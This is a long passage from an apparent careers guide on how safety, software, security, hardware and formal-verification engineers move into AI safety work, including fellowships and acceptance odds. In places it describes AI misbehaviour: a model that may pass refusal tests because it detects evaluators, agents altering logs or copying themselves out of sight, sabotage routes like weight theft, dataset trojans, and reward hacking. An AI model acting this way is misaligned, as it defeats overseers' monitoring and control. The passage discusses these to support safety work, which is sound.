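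The interviewees strongly agreed that methods like these would give their work a useful structure. They liked that STPA starts with the people a system might harm, and noticed that failure mode analysis helps little with how people and a model interact. But several steps looked difficult. A large model doesn't have separate parts for separate functions, so one researcher doubted that anyone could list what each part does. Another had found it very hard to get colleagues to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. Others asked how either method could be applied to a language model that has no single use.

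Many thought the companies would be the main obstacle. Product teams are rewarded for launches, and a hazard analysis can delay a launch. One product manager said companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change their engineering teams' incentives.

None of the interviewees was an expert in safety engineering, and Rismani and colleagues present the results as first impressions. The interviewees had just said that their work lacks structure, so they would probably have welcomed almost any structured method, and their approval is weak evidence for these two methods. Their objections are better evidence because they were based on specific systems the interviewees had worked on. The worry about models with no single use applies even more to today's leading models than to those of 2022.

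### Do the methods transfer?

A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines wrote in 2026 that the AI organisations they had talked to were always seriously sceptical that the discipline applied. The engineer blamed both sides, saying that many safety engineers assume their methods carry over unchanged or don't believe in AI risk at all, while many AI safety researchers rightly reject that assumption but also ignore the rest of the discipline's knowledge. This is one person's experience, but the complaint about safety engineers has some support. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a 2024 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one member said that of the colleagues they knew who were writing AI standards, only one or two had any experience of AI before they started.

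The sceptics' main argument is that safety engineering assumes designers can specify a system and already know how it can fail. Engineers know what a brake is for and how brakes have failed, for example, but nobody can write a complete specification of a language model, and the next model may fail in a way no earlier one did.

There is a strong argument against using failure mode analysis on large models. The method starts with a list of a system's functions, but a large model doesn't divide neatly into functions. The method also needs likelihoods that nobody has. One of Rismani's interviewees said they couldn't tell whether a future risk was 10% or 90% likely. Feakins and colleagues, who want safety engineering to have more influence on AI, also expect many of the field's quantitative methods to work poorly there.

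The argument is much weaker against STPA, which uses neither a list of known failures nor probabilities. Leveson and Thomas say an analysis can begin with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process. In the release example, the model was a single box in the diagram, and most of the problems arose among people whose duties the company could specify as precisely as it wanted.

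But representing the model as a single box leaves out much of what alignment researchers worry about. Perhaps the model refused dangerous requests on Monday because it had detected that the evaluators were testing it. STPA prompts analysts to ask whether their feedback could be wrong, so they might well list this as a possible cause. To check, they would need someone who could investigate the model itself, a skill that hazard analysis doesn't teach.

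*Engineering a safer world*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the AI Security Institute, adds that an AI agent, unlike a boiler, may be able to act on the people and systems that are supposed to control it. It could alter the logs its developer relies on, copy itself to computers the developer can't see, or help someone lobby against regulation. The author admires Leveson and says the institute used one of her diagrams as a starting point for some of its work on loss of control. The essay keeps her framework but concludes that controlling AI is partly a security problem, which seems right. Safety engineers who move into AI will have to learn to think about an opponent, which many have never had to do.

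The share of a system that is AI also matters. SRI, a research institute in California, describes a range from systems that use AI only for perception to systems in which AI does everything. If AI only recognises a runway in a camera image, ordinary software can check its answer against other instruments and overrule it, and an aviation engineer knows how to design such a check. If an AI agent runs the whole operation, there is much less ordinary engineering around it to rely on.

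Engineers usually define risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, which causes trouble when the harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability of it produces an infinite risk. They suggest using the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule instead, which requires precautions unless they are grossly disproportionate to the harm. That doesn't really help, because no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. Somebody still has to decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable, and experience in nuclear safety isn't enough to decide it.

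Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, raises a separate objection to safety cases. Its article *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that asking researchers to show that a model is safe encourages them to look for reasons to think so. The company very likely wouldn't stop if they failed to show it, and would want the document to make it look good. Redwood prefers a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides. The same article gives the best reply, that developers should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, "they can't show it's safe" is a reason to stop, while "there's no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue.

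Feakins and colleagues answer that safety engineers already know about this problem and call it "paper safety". They are right, but engineers in other industries have had outside help with it. British law, for example, requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations. AI has no comparable body of industry standards, so a company that writes a safety case largely decides for itself what counts as a good one.

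### Where AI organisations use safety cases, and whom they hire

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), researchers at GovAI proposed safety cases as a tool for governing advanced AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, and the AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have helped write outline safety cases, including one arguing that a model can't give much help with cyberattacks.

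Anthropic later wrote a safety case for a model that people were using. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a roughly 60-page document arguing that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Bowman, a researcher at the company, says the team called it a risk report because "safety case" suggests methods grounded in decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have. The name they chose is more modest, though the aircraft batteries show that engineers' statistics can be badly wrong too.

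The team had planned to argue independently that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't try, and that the company would catch it if it did. None of the three arguments was strong enough. The model could do a fair amount of harm if nobody was watching. The team found no hidden harmful goals in it but couldn't rule out rare lapses, and the monitoring was incomplete. So they listed nine routes to a catastrophe, such as the model stealing its own weights, and argued against each one separately. METR and another team at Anthropic reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but disputed some details.

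Most of the team's work over the last several months was asking hundreds of people who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how soon that person would respond. The team found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, was important to two or three of the nine routes. A systems safety engineer would recognise this questioning as drawing a control structure and checking its feedback. It is better evidence than the interview study that the discipline applies to AI, because it involved a real model and found a real weakness.

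The report took about six months, and Anthropic published it months after releasing the model, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release it. Anthropic's first risk report under its revised safety policy is 104 pages long and, unlike the earlier report, feeds into decisions about releases, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy.

Safety engineers could also work in government policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds researchers fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear safety regulation to AI, including its rules on liability and incident reporting. People who have worked under those rules know which ones improve plant safety and which mostly add paperwork.

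There is less evidence that AI organisations are recruiting safety engineers to write their safety cases. An advertisement for safety case researchers on the job board Jobijoba lists research experience in machine learning or a related field first among the desirable qualifications. Applicants need only some of these qualifications, so a nuclear engineer could apply. But someone who has spent 15 years writing safety cases might look less qualified than a machine learning researcher who has never written one, particularly as employers find credentials from other professions hard to judge. Mylius had AI work to show employers: a course project, a hazard analysis and a tool that people at MIT now use.

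## Where do software, security and hardware engineers fit?

Software and security engineers, unlike safety engineers, rarely have to persuade AI organisations that their methods apply to AI, because an AI company needs them for much the same reasons as any other technology company. Their main difficulty is working out how much machine learning to study first. Hardware engineers and specialists in formal verification probably have fewer jobs open to them, although some of the more ambitious proposals for governing AI depend on their skills.

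### Software engineers

An early guide for software engineers, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), drew on an interview with Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI. It said that some jobs on safety teams required no machine learning experience. Applicants for these jobs needed a technical degree or comparable experience, enough skill to pass a Google software engineering interview, an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Other jobs required practice in writing and debugging machine learning algorithms, at least 200 hours by the guide's estimate.

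Ziegler had done this himself. In January 2018 he was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study, then worked on reinforcement learning full time with a housemate for about six weeks. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending roughly two hours on each including discussion, so they spent most of the six weeks programming. They rebuilt a handful of well-known algorithms, which took two to ten days each, and ran them on simple games and then on harder ones such as Breakout.

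Debugging these algorithms takes practice because a faulty one often still learns. A mistake in an ordinary program may cause a crash or an obviously wrong answer, but a mistake in a game-playing program may only make it play a bit worse, and the programmer can't tell whether the cause is a bug or a difficult game. Ziegler and his housemate reread their code and tracked measurements such as how random the program's choices were. They kept working on one algorithm until their version nearly matched OpenAI's. Ziegler then interviewed for the safety team and got the job. He had the advantage of advice from the team's leader. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the mathematics.

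Jones (2021) argued in *AI safety needs great engineers* that the best engineers needed even less preparation. Andy Jones worked at Anthropic, where every engineer had been a great software engineer before joining. Jones's only firm requirements were being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. Experience with machine learning papers, experience with distributed systems and having thought a lot about AI safety were nice to have, and several colleagues had one or none of these.

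Jones argued that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had made it possible to run experiments on problems that people could previously only predict. These experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage software on that scale, so it made sense to hire engineers who had. Jones also meant to write a companion post on how to reach the required standard, which would have been more useful than the first post to a mechanical engineer who programs a little, but it proved much harder to write than expected.

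80,000 Hours still tells strong software engineers that they could apply for research contributor jobs now, even without a machine learning background, though it says such a background helps. It also warns that the jobs are hard to get and that some people will need several years to prepare. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no prior machine learning experience.

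That figure is encouraging, but it covers the whole company, including people who build products and keep servers running. It also includes people who joined years ago, and it doesn't show how many applicants without machine learning experience the company turned down. Anthropic's advertisement for alignment researchers does ask for some experience of empirical AI research.

Jones and the careers page tell engineers to apply for engineering jobs. According to Jones, many engineers assume that engineers only tidy up researchers' prototypes, so they apply for research jobs and then do badly because the interviewers are looking for different strengths. Anthropic says its engineers do a lot of research and are often first authors of its papers.

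The material engineers should study has changed more. Ziegler learned to train game-playing programs, while *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends Python, the machine learning library PyTorch, and a tutorial on rebuilding GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. Engineers still learn by rebuilding something that already exists and finding out why their version performs worse.

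### Safety work on AI products

AI companies also need engineers to build safety measures into their products. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for a *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* to train models that detect harmful behaviour. Suppose such a detector wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand. A researcher who tries it on 5,000 harmless requests will see about five mistakes and may be satisfied. If the product handles 100 million harmless requests a day, the detector will block 100,000 of them. The engineer has to bring that number down without letting more dangerous requests through or slowing every answer.

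The companies' own engineers usually get these jobs because they know where the relevant code is, which teams maintain it and what standards a change has to meet. An outsider can't learn this before joining. The managers MATS Research interviewed added that the work takes senior software skills, which people usually develop over years in industry. AI coding tools may strengthen the preference for experience, since senior engineers are better at noticing when a model has written badly designed code.

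Some of the organisations suggested that fellowships should let people work together on a large codebase. This would teach fellows to find their way around other people's code, a skill many of them lack, though they would still have to learn each company's systems after joining.

An experienced engineer could instead take an ordinary job at an AI company and move to safety work later. The 2018 guide suggested this to people who couldn't get a safety job straight away. But the engineer might never make the move, and may spend years making AI more capable. 80,000 Hours says people disagree about whether such work does harm.

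### Robotics engineers

Alex Irpan moved from Google DeepMind's robotics team to its AI safety team in 2024. He had been in robotics for eight years, longer than his manager or his two previous managers. In a blog post, he gives several reasons for the move, including boredom, curiosity about whether he could do it, and his view of where AI was going.

Irpan specialized in reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. Robotics researchers had largely turned from it to imitation learning, which is easier to debug and has the robot copy demonstrations, while developers of language models were finding new uses for reinforcement learning. Irpan also expected software-only AI agents to work before general-purpose robots did, and he had always cared more about the agents than the hardware.

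The problems Irpan describes in AI safety would be familiar to anyone who has trained a robot. A system's actual objective can easily differ from the one its designers intended. For instance, a robot rewarded whenever a camera sees its hand over a block may learn to put its hand in front of the lens. The system may also meet a situation nobody thought to test. Robotics researchers deal with both problems by watching closely what the machine does, but Irpan doubts that this will be enough for systems that outperform people or produce millions of outputs a second.

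A colleague made a good case that Irpan should stay in robotics, because research rewards specialists and the field was specialised enough to give him an advantage. Irpan answered that other parts of AI would soon face the kinds of problems robotics already had, so some of his experience would still be useful. He planned to choose projects that used it while he caught up on the rest. He had also followed AI safety for some time and thought he could risk failing.

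Irpan was already a machine learning researcher, so his case is much more useful to people who train robots than to those who design gearboxes or motor controllers. He also kept the same employer, so he didn't have to convince a new one that his eight years of robotics experience was relevant, which may well be the hardest part for someone applying from outside.

### Security engineers

Job advertisements suggest strong demand for security skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board over the three years to March 2026. Of these, 645 were at six AI developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The job board had labelled 48.7% of those as needing information security skills, compared with 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. A posting could have more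 than one label.

The 48.7% is security's share of these companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours board, which lists only their safety, policy and security jobs, so it partly reflects the board's decision to include security. The number of postings can also differ from the number of jobs, because a company can advertise one vacancy twice or hire several people through one advertisement. Still, security makes up a large part of the work that 80,000 Hours considers important at these companies. In the whole set of postings, which includes nonprofits, universities and governments, the share was 18.7%.

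About 41% of the companies' security postings were also labelled as software engineering, so security specialists who can build software have more postings to choose from. Most of the security postings, however, didn't list software engineering among the main skills.

Guarding the weights is much like guarding a bank's customer records, but some attacks are specific to machine learning. In a dataset trojan, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until it sees a particular phrase. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to build a copy, without breaking into the company's computers. A security engineer from a bank would have to learn how developers train and run models before being much help against either.

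*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for this work. The first AI Security Bootcamp, in London in August 2025, was a four-week course for researchers and engineers who needed to learn about security. It covered cryptography, networks, the security of AI chips and their supply chain, and attacks on models. The second was planned as a seven-day course in Singapore in 2026 for experienced security professionals who needed to learn about AI. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* gives similar professionals four months of mostly remote research in small teams. AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* is free, lasts two to six weeks and takes people with no security background.

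Nitzan Shulman, the security lead of the Singapore course, has made this move. According to the AI Security Bootcamp announcement, Shulman has more than six years' experience of security research on internet-connected devices, robots, malware and AI, and is now head of cyber security at the Heron AI Security Initiative. The announcement doesn't cover how Shulman made the move or how long it took.

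These engineers may need fairly little AI safety background. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several leaders considered a BlueDot course or a fellowship enough for someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. They excluded jobs in technical AI research, so this would apply more to someone protecting a company's servers than to someone studying new attacks on models.

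It is less clear how long the demand will last. Anthropic's advertisement for its security fellowship says that Claude can outperform human teams in some cybersecurity competitions and helps find weaknesses in the company's own code. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls for a forecast of how models like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, will change security work. AI will probably take over the search for bugs before it takes over decisions about which employees to trust with model weights, so people who only look for bugs have more reason to worry.

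### Hardware and electrical engineers

Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than ideas or data, so people hope to use chips to check what AI developers are doing.

Suppose two countries agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model without telling the other. A developer in one of them runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second:

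10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × (8.64 × 10⁶) = 8.64 × 10²⁵

This is within the limit, but another 16 days would exceed it. The other country would want proof that the developer had stopped, and the developer wouldn't want foreign inspectors looking at its model or data.

The chips themselves could supply the proof. Each would count its operations and sign the count with a secret key that never leaves the chip. An inspector with the matching public key could confirm the count was genuine without seeing anything else. The chips would also have to record which of them had worked together, or the developer could pass off one large training run as several small ones.

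The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes adding similar mechanisms, called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), to AI chips. They could enforce an agreement automatically as well as verify it, for example by stopping a training run at the limit. The design would be open for anyone to inspect, so that rival countries could all trust it.

Electrical engineers would have a lot to do here, because the proposal requires the chips to resist tampering even by governments. A government that owns a chip can spend months cutting it open and studying it in a laboratory. It may not need to open the chip, since power consumption and radio emissions can reveal the key inside. In a talk on the subject, the alignment researcher davidad adds that the mechanism mustn't become a way to spy on the chip's owner. An agreement would also have to deal with chips made before the mechanism existed.

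Other hardware work in AI safety involves more writing than design. Hardware experts can forecast AI progress from trends in computing power, advise governments on controlling chip exports, or help safety-minded AI companies with their own hardware needs, according to an 80,000 Hours list quoted in *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* Chip export controls are now an active political issue. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* reports that in January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely.

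The same guide says that explaining technical matters clearly to non-experts often matters more in these jobs than being at the frontier of research. Some government posts require US citizenship and a security clearance, so engineers who aren't US citizens can't take them. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware* advises anyone considering this route to learn about AI governance as well. An electrical engineer may already know the mathematics and physics but not how an export rule comes into force.

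Public accounts of people taking this route are much harder to find than arguments for it. davidad's background is in computer science and neuroscience, not chip design. In *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*, someone who got the idea from 80,000 Hours explores the career in the first person, so it is more useful for choosing a direction than for estimating the chance of being hired.

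### Specialists in formal verification

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a stated property, written precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A test runs the program on some inputs, while a proof can cover every input of a given kind, including ones nobody would think to test.

Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude produced them for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that the programs wouldn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику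 для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. No specialist could read them all, and none needs to, because a program checks them. But somebody still has to read the statements that Claude proved and decide whether they are worth proving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these statements covered 239 places where the tests feed data into the libraries, and that they apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. Proving that a program won't crash also doesn't show that it gives the right answer.

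Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this being true, but a simple example supports them. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that a program for sorting numbers always gives its output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The engineer also has to specify that the output contains the same numbers as the input. That is easy to forget, and specifications are much harder to get right for more complicated programs.

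Specialists can also help extend the method to harder systems. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program running on x86 processors, which are much more common and notably harder to model than the type in Anthropic's project. The two companies combined leading AI models with guidance from experts. Their proof covers the compiled program that the processor runs, so an error in the compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine instructions, can't undermine the result.

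Formal verification's most realistic uses in AI safety are for the software around a language model, because nobody knows how to write down everything the model itself should do. A company might want a proof that the server holding its weights never sends out more than 10 megabytes an hour. If the weights took up a terabyte, a thief would need over 11 years to extract them that way. The proof would not cover an employee who copied the weights onto a portable drive, or a second server that someone had forgotten. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification, but points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

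AI safety has some paid work of this kind. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) is a newsletter whose writer received a grant for communications and strategy on the subject. Heidy Khlaaf also began in formal verification, but OpenAI hired her years before AI could do much of it. Specialists whose main skill is writing long proofs by hand have lost much of their advantage. Those who are good at deciding what a system should guarantee are in a better position, but that may not last long, because Anthropic's project produced many of its statements automatically too.

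### Tasks and gaps by field

The last column of this table rates the evidence that people from each field can do the work and get hired for it.

| Previous field | Nearest AI safety task | Main gap | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Building and running experiments on models | Debugging machine learning code, and research experience for some teams | Fairly strong for excellent programmers, weak for others |
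| Large-scale product engineering | Building safeguards into AI products | Knowledge of the company's own systems | Moderate: MATS Research's interviews, which suggest that companies prefer their own staff |
| Robotics | Training and testing AI agents | Language models | Weak: one case, Irpan, who already did machine learning research |
| Security | Protecting weights and the computers that hold them | How developers train and run models | Strong on demand, weak on how people move |
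| Hardware and electrical engineering | Designing chips that can verify an agreement, or advising on chip policy | AI governance, and defending a chip against its owner | Weak: detailed proposals, but few accounts of moves |
| Formal verification | Deciding what critical software must guarantee, and checking the assumptions | Knowing which guarantees matter for AI safety | Strong that the work is changing, weak on hiring |

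## How does the route from course to fellowship to job work?

Engineers whose skills suit AI safety still have to convince an employer of this, and many would-be researchers do so by completing training programmes first. Kairos, which runs several of these programmes, describes the usual sequence in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) as a BlueDot course, ARENA, a project with SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a MATS fellowship and then a junior research job. Nobody has to follow this order and many people skip stages, but each stage tends to give people something they will be asked for at the next.

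### Course, technical training and first project

Suppose Helen, the safety engineer with 22 years in chemical plants, starts this route in 2026, aged 45. A BlueDot course would teach her the field's main arguments, its vocabulary and the names of its organisations. It might also give her a project to show employers, as it did for Simon Mylius.

ARENA, which teaches five weeks of machine learning, would be harder for Helen to get into because of its coding test. If she has never written much code, she might need a year of evening study before she could apply. The training can help in a later fellowship. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one former fellow wished they had done MATS a year later, because ARENA had since improved their machine learning skills.

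SPAR is part-time, remote and unpaid, so Helen could keep her job. In a 2025 online debate titled *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, someone from MATS said SPAR's latest intake was about 300 people, roughly three times MATS's. SPAR applicants choose from projects that mentors have proposed and answer questions about each one.

One person who logged their applications spent nine hours applying for five SPAR projects, including two half-hour interviews. SPAR rejected them from all five. Both interviewers then got in touch to ask whether they had got a place, and were surprised that they hadn't. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, and SPAR let them in. The applicant believed that about 18% of people who applied in that round got places.

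A SPAR project would give Helen a piece of research and a mentor who could write her a reference, which may be worth as much as the research.

### Full-time fellowships

MATS's next programme starts in January 2027 and lasts 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week, in Berkeley or London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows receive $1,600 a week, housing, travel, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. The programme includes workshops and seminars, but fellows learn mostly by doing a research project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager. A fellow with a strong project and the mentor's endorsement can apply for another 6 or 12 months of funding.

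MATS makes some exceptions for people with other responsibilities. An exceptionally strong candidate can work 20 hours a week, and many mentors are open to remote fellows. Helen might need both if she has children at school in another city.

Pivotal runs a shorter fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot programme in April. *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, an advertisement on Harvard's careers site, gives Pivotal's stipend for early 2026. The figure for Anthropic's stipend comes from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of an older programme page, and may have changed.

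| Fellowship | Length | Pay | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing | 6 or 12 more months, for about 80% of those who apply |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000 to £8,000, plus meals | Up to 6 more months, for about 90% in the last round |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | A job at Anthropic, for over 35% of past fellows |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | A monthly stipend | Unknown until the first group finishes in February 2027 |

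Terms vary between rounds and programmes. MATS's autumn 2026 fellowship lasted 10 weeks and paid $5,000 a month. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, pays fellows on its Astra programme $8,400 a month.

The two companies' programmes also differ in how closely fellows work with the company. At Anthropic, staff pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the person who proposed it. OpenAI gives its fellows mentors and credits to use its models, but no access to its internal systems, so they use the models much as paying customers do. Neither company requires particular credentials. Anthropic says fellows don't need a PhD, published papers or previous machine learning experience, and that people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity have done well.

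### How programmes choose

MATS has the most elaborate process. Everyone starts with a general application, which includes two answers of 200 to 600 words, the names of two referees, and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants for empirical research then take one or two assessments of their research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who pass apply to particular streams, each a research agenda led by one or more mentors. Mentors often interview applicants or set them a work test before ranking them. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to match applicants with streams.

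The person who kept the log spent 22 hours applying to MATS: 4 on the general application, 13 on questions for individual streams, 2 on a coding test, and 3 on a work test from a mentor they hadn't applied to. They got full marks in the coding test but no offer from MATS. They spent about 61 hours applying to seven programmes and received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra. The ERA application took only 3.5 hours. For someone like Helen, with a full-time job, 61 hours is about two months of weekday evenings at an hour and a half each.

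*MATS fellow selection* (2026) suggests that luck strongly affects the results. The analysis names no author or publisher but seems to use MATS's internal records of five intakes. It is also the source for MATS's scoring formula and applicant numbers, so all of these figures need some caution.

According to the analysis, coding scores predicted who got into MATS. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the intake. Among those who got in, coding scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Coding may still matter, because people with very low scores rarely got in and nobody knows how they would have done. The whole application accounted for only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, so a narrow rejection is weak evidence of how good a researcher someone would be.

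The same analysis found that references from people at AI safety organisations helped applicants more than other references. Helen's best referee is probably the director of a chemical company, which puts her at a disadvantage and gives her a good reason to do a SPAR project first. Another option is to apply again. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the same analysis, reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages.

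MATS forbids applicants from using a language model to write their answers unless a test specifically allows it. According to the unsigned analysis, MATS itself used a language model to screen and score applications in summer 2026. Other programmes may be more cautious. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that their staff are usually very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, and that people reading thousands of applications have little time for each.

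### Acceptance rates and the value of applying

Acceptance rates for the same programme can differ because they count different applicants. In summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Roughly four in ten entrants did not complete every stage. MATS's advice to applicants gives the range as 4% to 7%. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers, a rate of 5.5%. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, and about 20% of them received offers.

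Pivotal's rate is typically around 3%. Zurek's review puts many technical fellowships below 3%, citing unpublished research of its own.

People naturally respond to these odds by applying to several programmes. If someone has a 5% chance at each of five fellowships, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Someone who applies to five programmes would have a 23% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. But the decisions are related, because programmes look for many of the same qualities. Astra also reuses the coding score and references from an applicant's MATS application.

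Suppose that out of every 100 applicants, 10 have a 32% chance at each programme and the other 90 have a 2% chance, so the average is still 5%. After five applications, a strong applicant has an 85% chance of at least one offer and a weaker one has a 10% chance. The average across all 100 is 17%, compared with 23% if everyone had a 5% chance at each programme. An applicant can't tell from a published rate which group they belong to. Interviews are a better guide, and somebody who has reached two final rounds without an offer has more reason to continue than somebody who has failed at the first stage five times.

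Astra made an offer to the applicant whom MATS rejected, so programmes don't completely agree on whom to accept. Applying to five therefore gives a better chance of an offer than applying to one.

Pivotal's *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* includes a simple calculator meant to help people decide. Suppose an application takes 10 hours and the applicant values an hour at $50. That is $500 of time, so at a 3.5% chance of success, applying is worthwhile only if a place is worth at least $500 ÷ 0.035, or about $14,300, to them. A place that leads to a new career could easily be worth that. Most people who are rejected early spend much less than 10 hours, but the calculation leaves out how discouraging a series of rejections can be. Pivotal has since shortened its main form so that most people can finish it in under an hour.

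### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, though some of them may not have an employer. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents were working or interning in alignment, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and had begun to doubt whether they could make a difference.

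Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to join the company full time. These figures cover all cohorts, while an unofficial copy of Anthropic's older page put the share hired from the first cohort at over 40%. The fellowship in effect gives Anthropic a four-month work test, which shows much more about how someone does research than a few interviews could.

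In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compared nine fellowships using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be still working in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement without a formal definition of AI safety work, and describes it as only a rough indication. The sample also excludes anyone who didn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who had left the field might well not mention it.

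Clay's figures on people who did more than one fellowship are firmer. About 12% had done another fellowship before the one Clay studied, and 11% did another afterwards. At MATS, 33 of 218 people had done one before and 15 did one after. At ERA, 8 of 84 had done one before and 17 did one after, which suggests that some people use ERA as preparation for other programmes.

In the profiles, Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. The true numbers are probably higher, because people are less likely to list the less selective programmes. Still, most MATS fellows in the sample hadn't listed any earlier fellowship, so Helen shouldn't assume she has to complete every stage of the usual route.

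### Why alumni surveys overstate success

For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked at how 17 programmes measure their results. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates got "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

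MATS is one of the more open programmes, but only 72 of its roughly 157 alumni answered its 2024 survey. About 56 of those 72, or 78%, were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were working on it, to 90%, if all of them were. It is likely to be below 78%, because successful alumni have more reason to reply.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't show what the programme caused, because programmes choose able, highly motivated people, and many of them would have found a way into AI safety anyway. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of the MATS respondents would have come without a stipend. People willing to do three months of unpaid research would probably have done some research even if MATS had rejected them.

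A fair way to measure a programme's effect is to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. The two groups should be about equally good, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. Suppose that 18 months after the decision, 75% of those just above the cut-off work full time in AI safety, compared with 55% of those just below. The programme could truthfully report 75% on its website, but it has raised the share by about 20 percentage points.

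Programmes already have the old application scores, and researchers could often find people's current jobs from public profiles, without a survey. Programmes would need to deal with privacy first, because applicants gave their details for another purpose. Commenters suggested defining success in advance and having someone classify people's jobs without knowing who had been a fellow.

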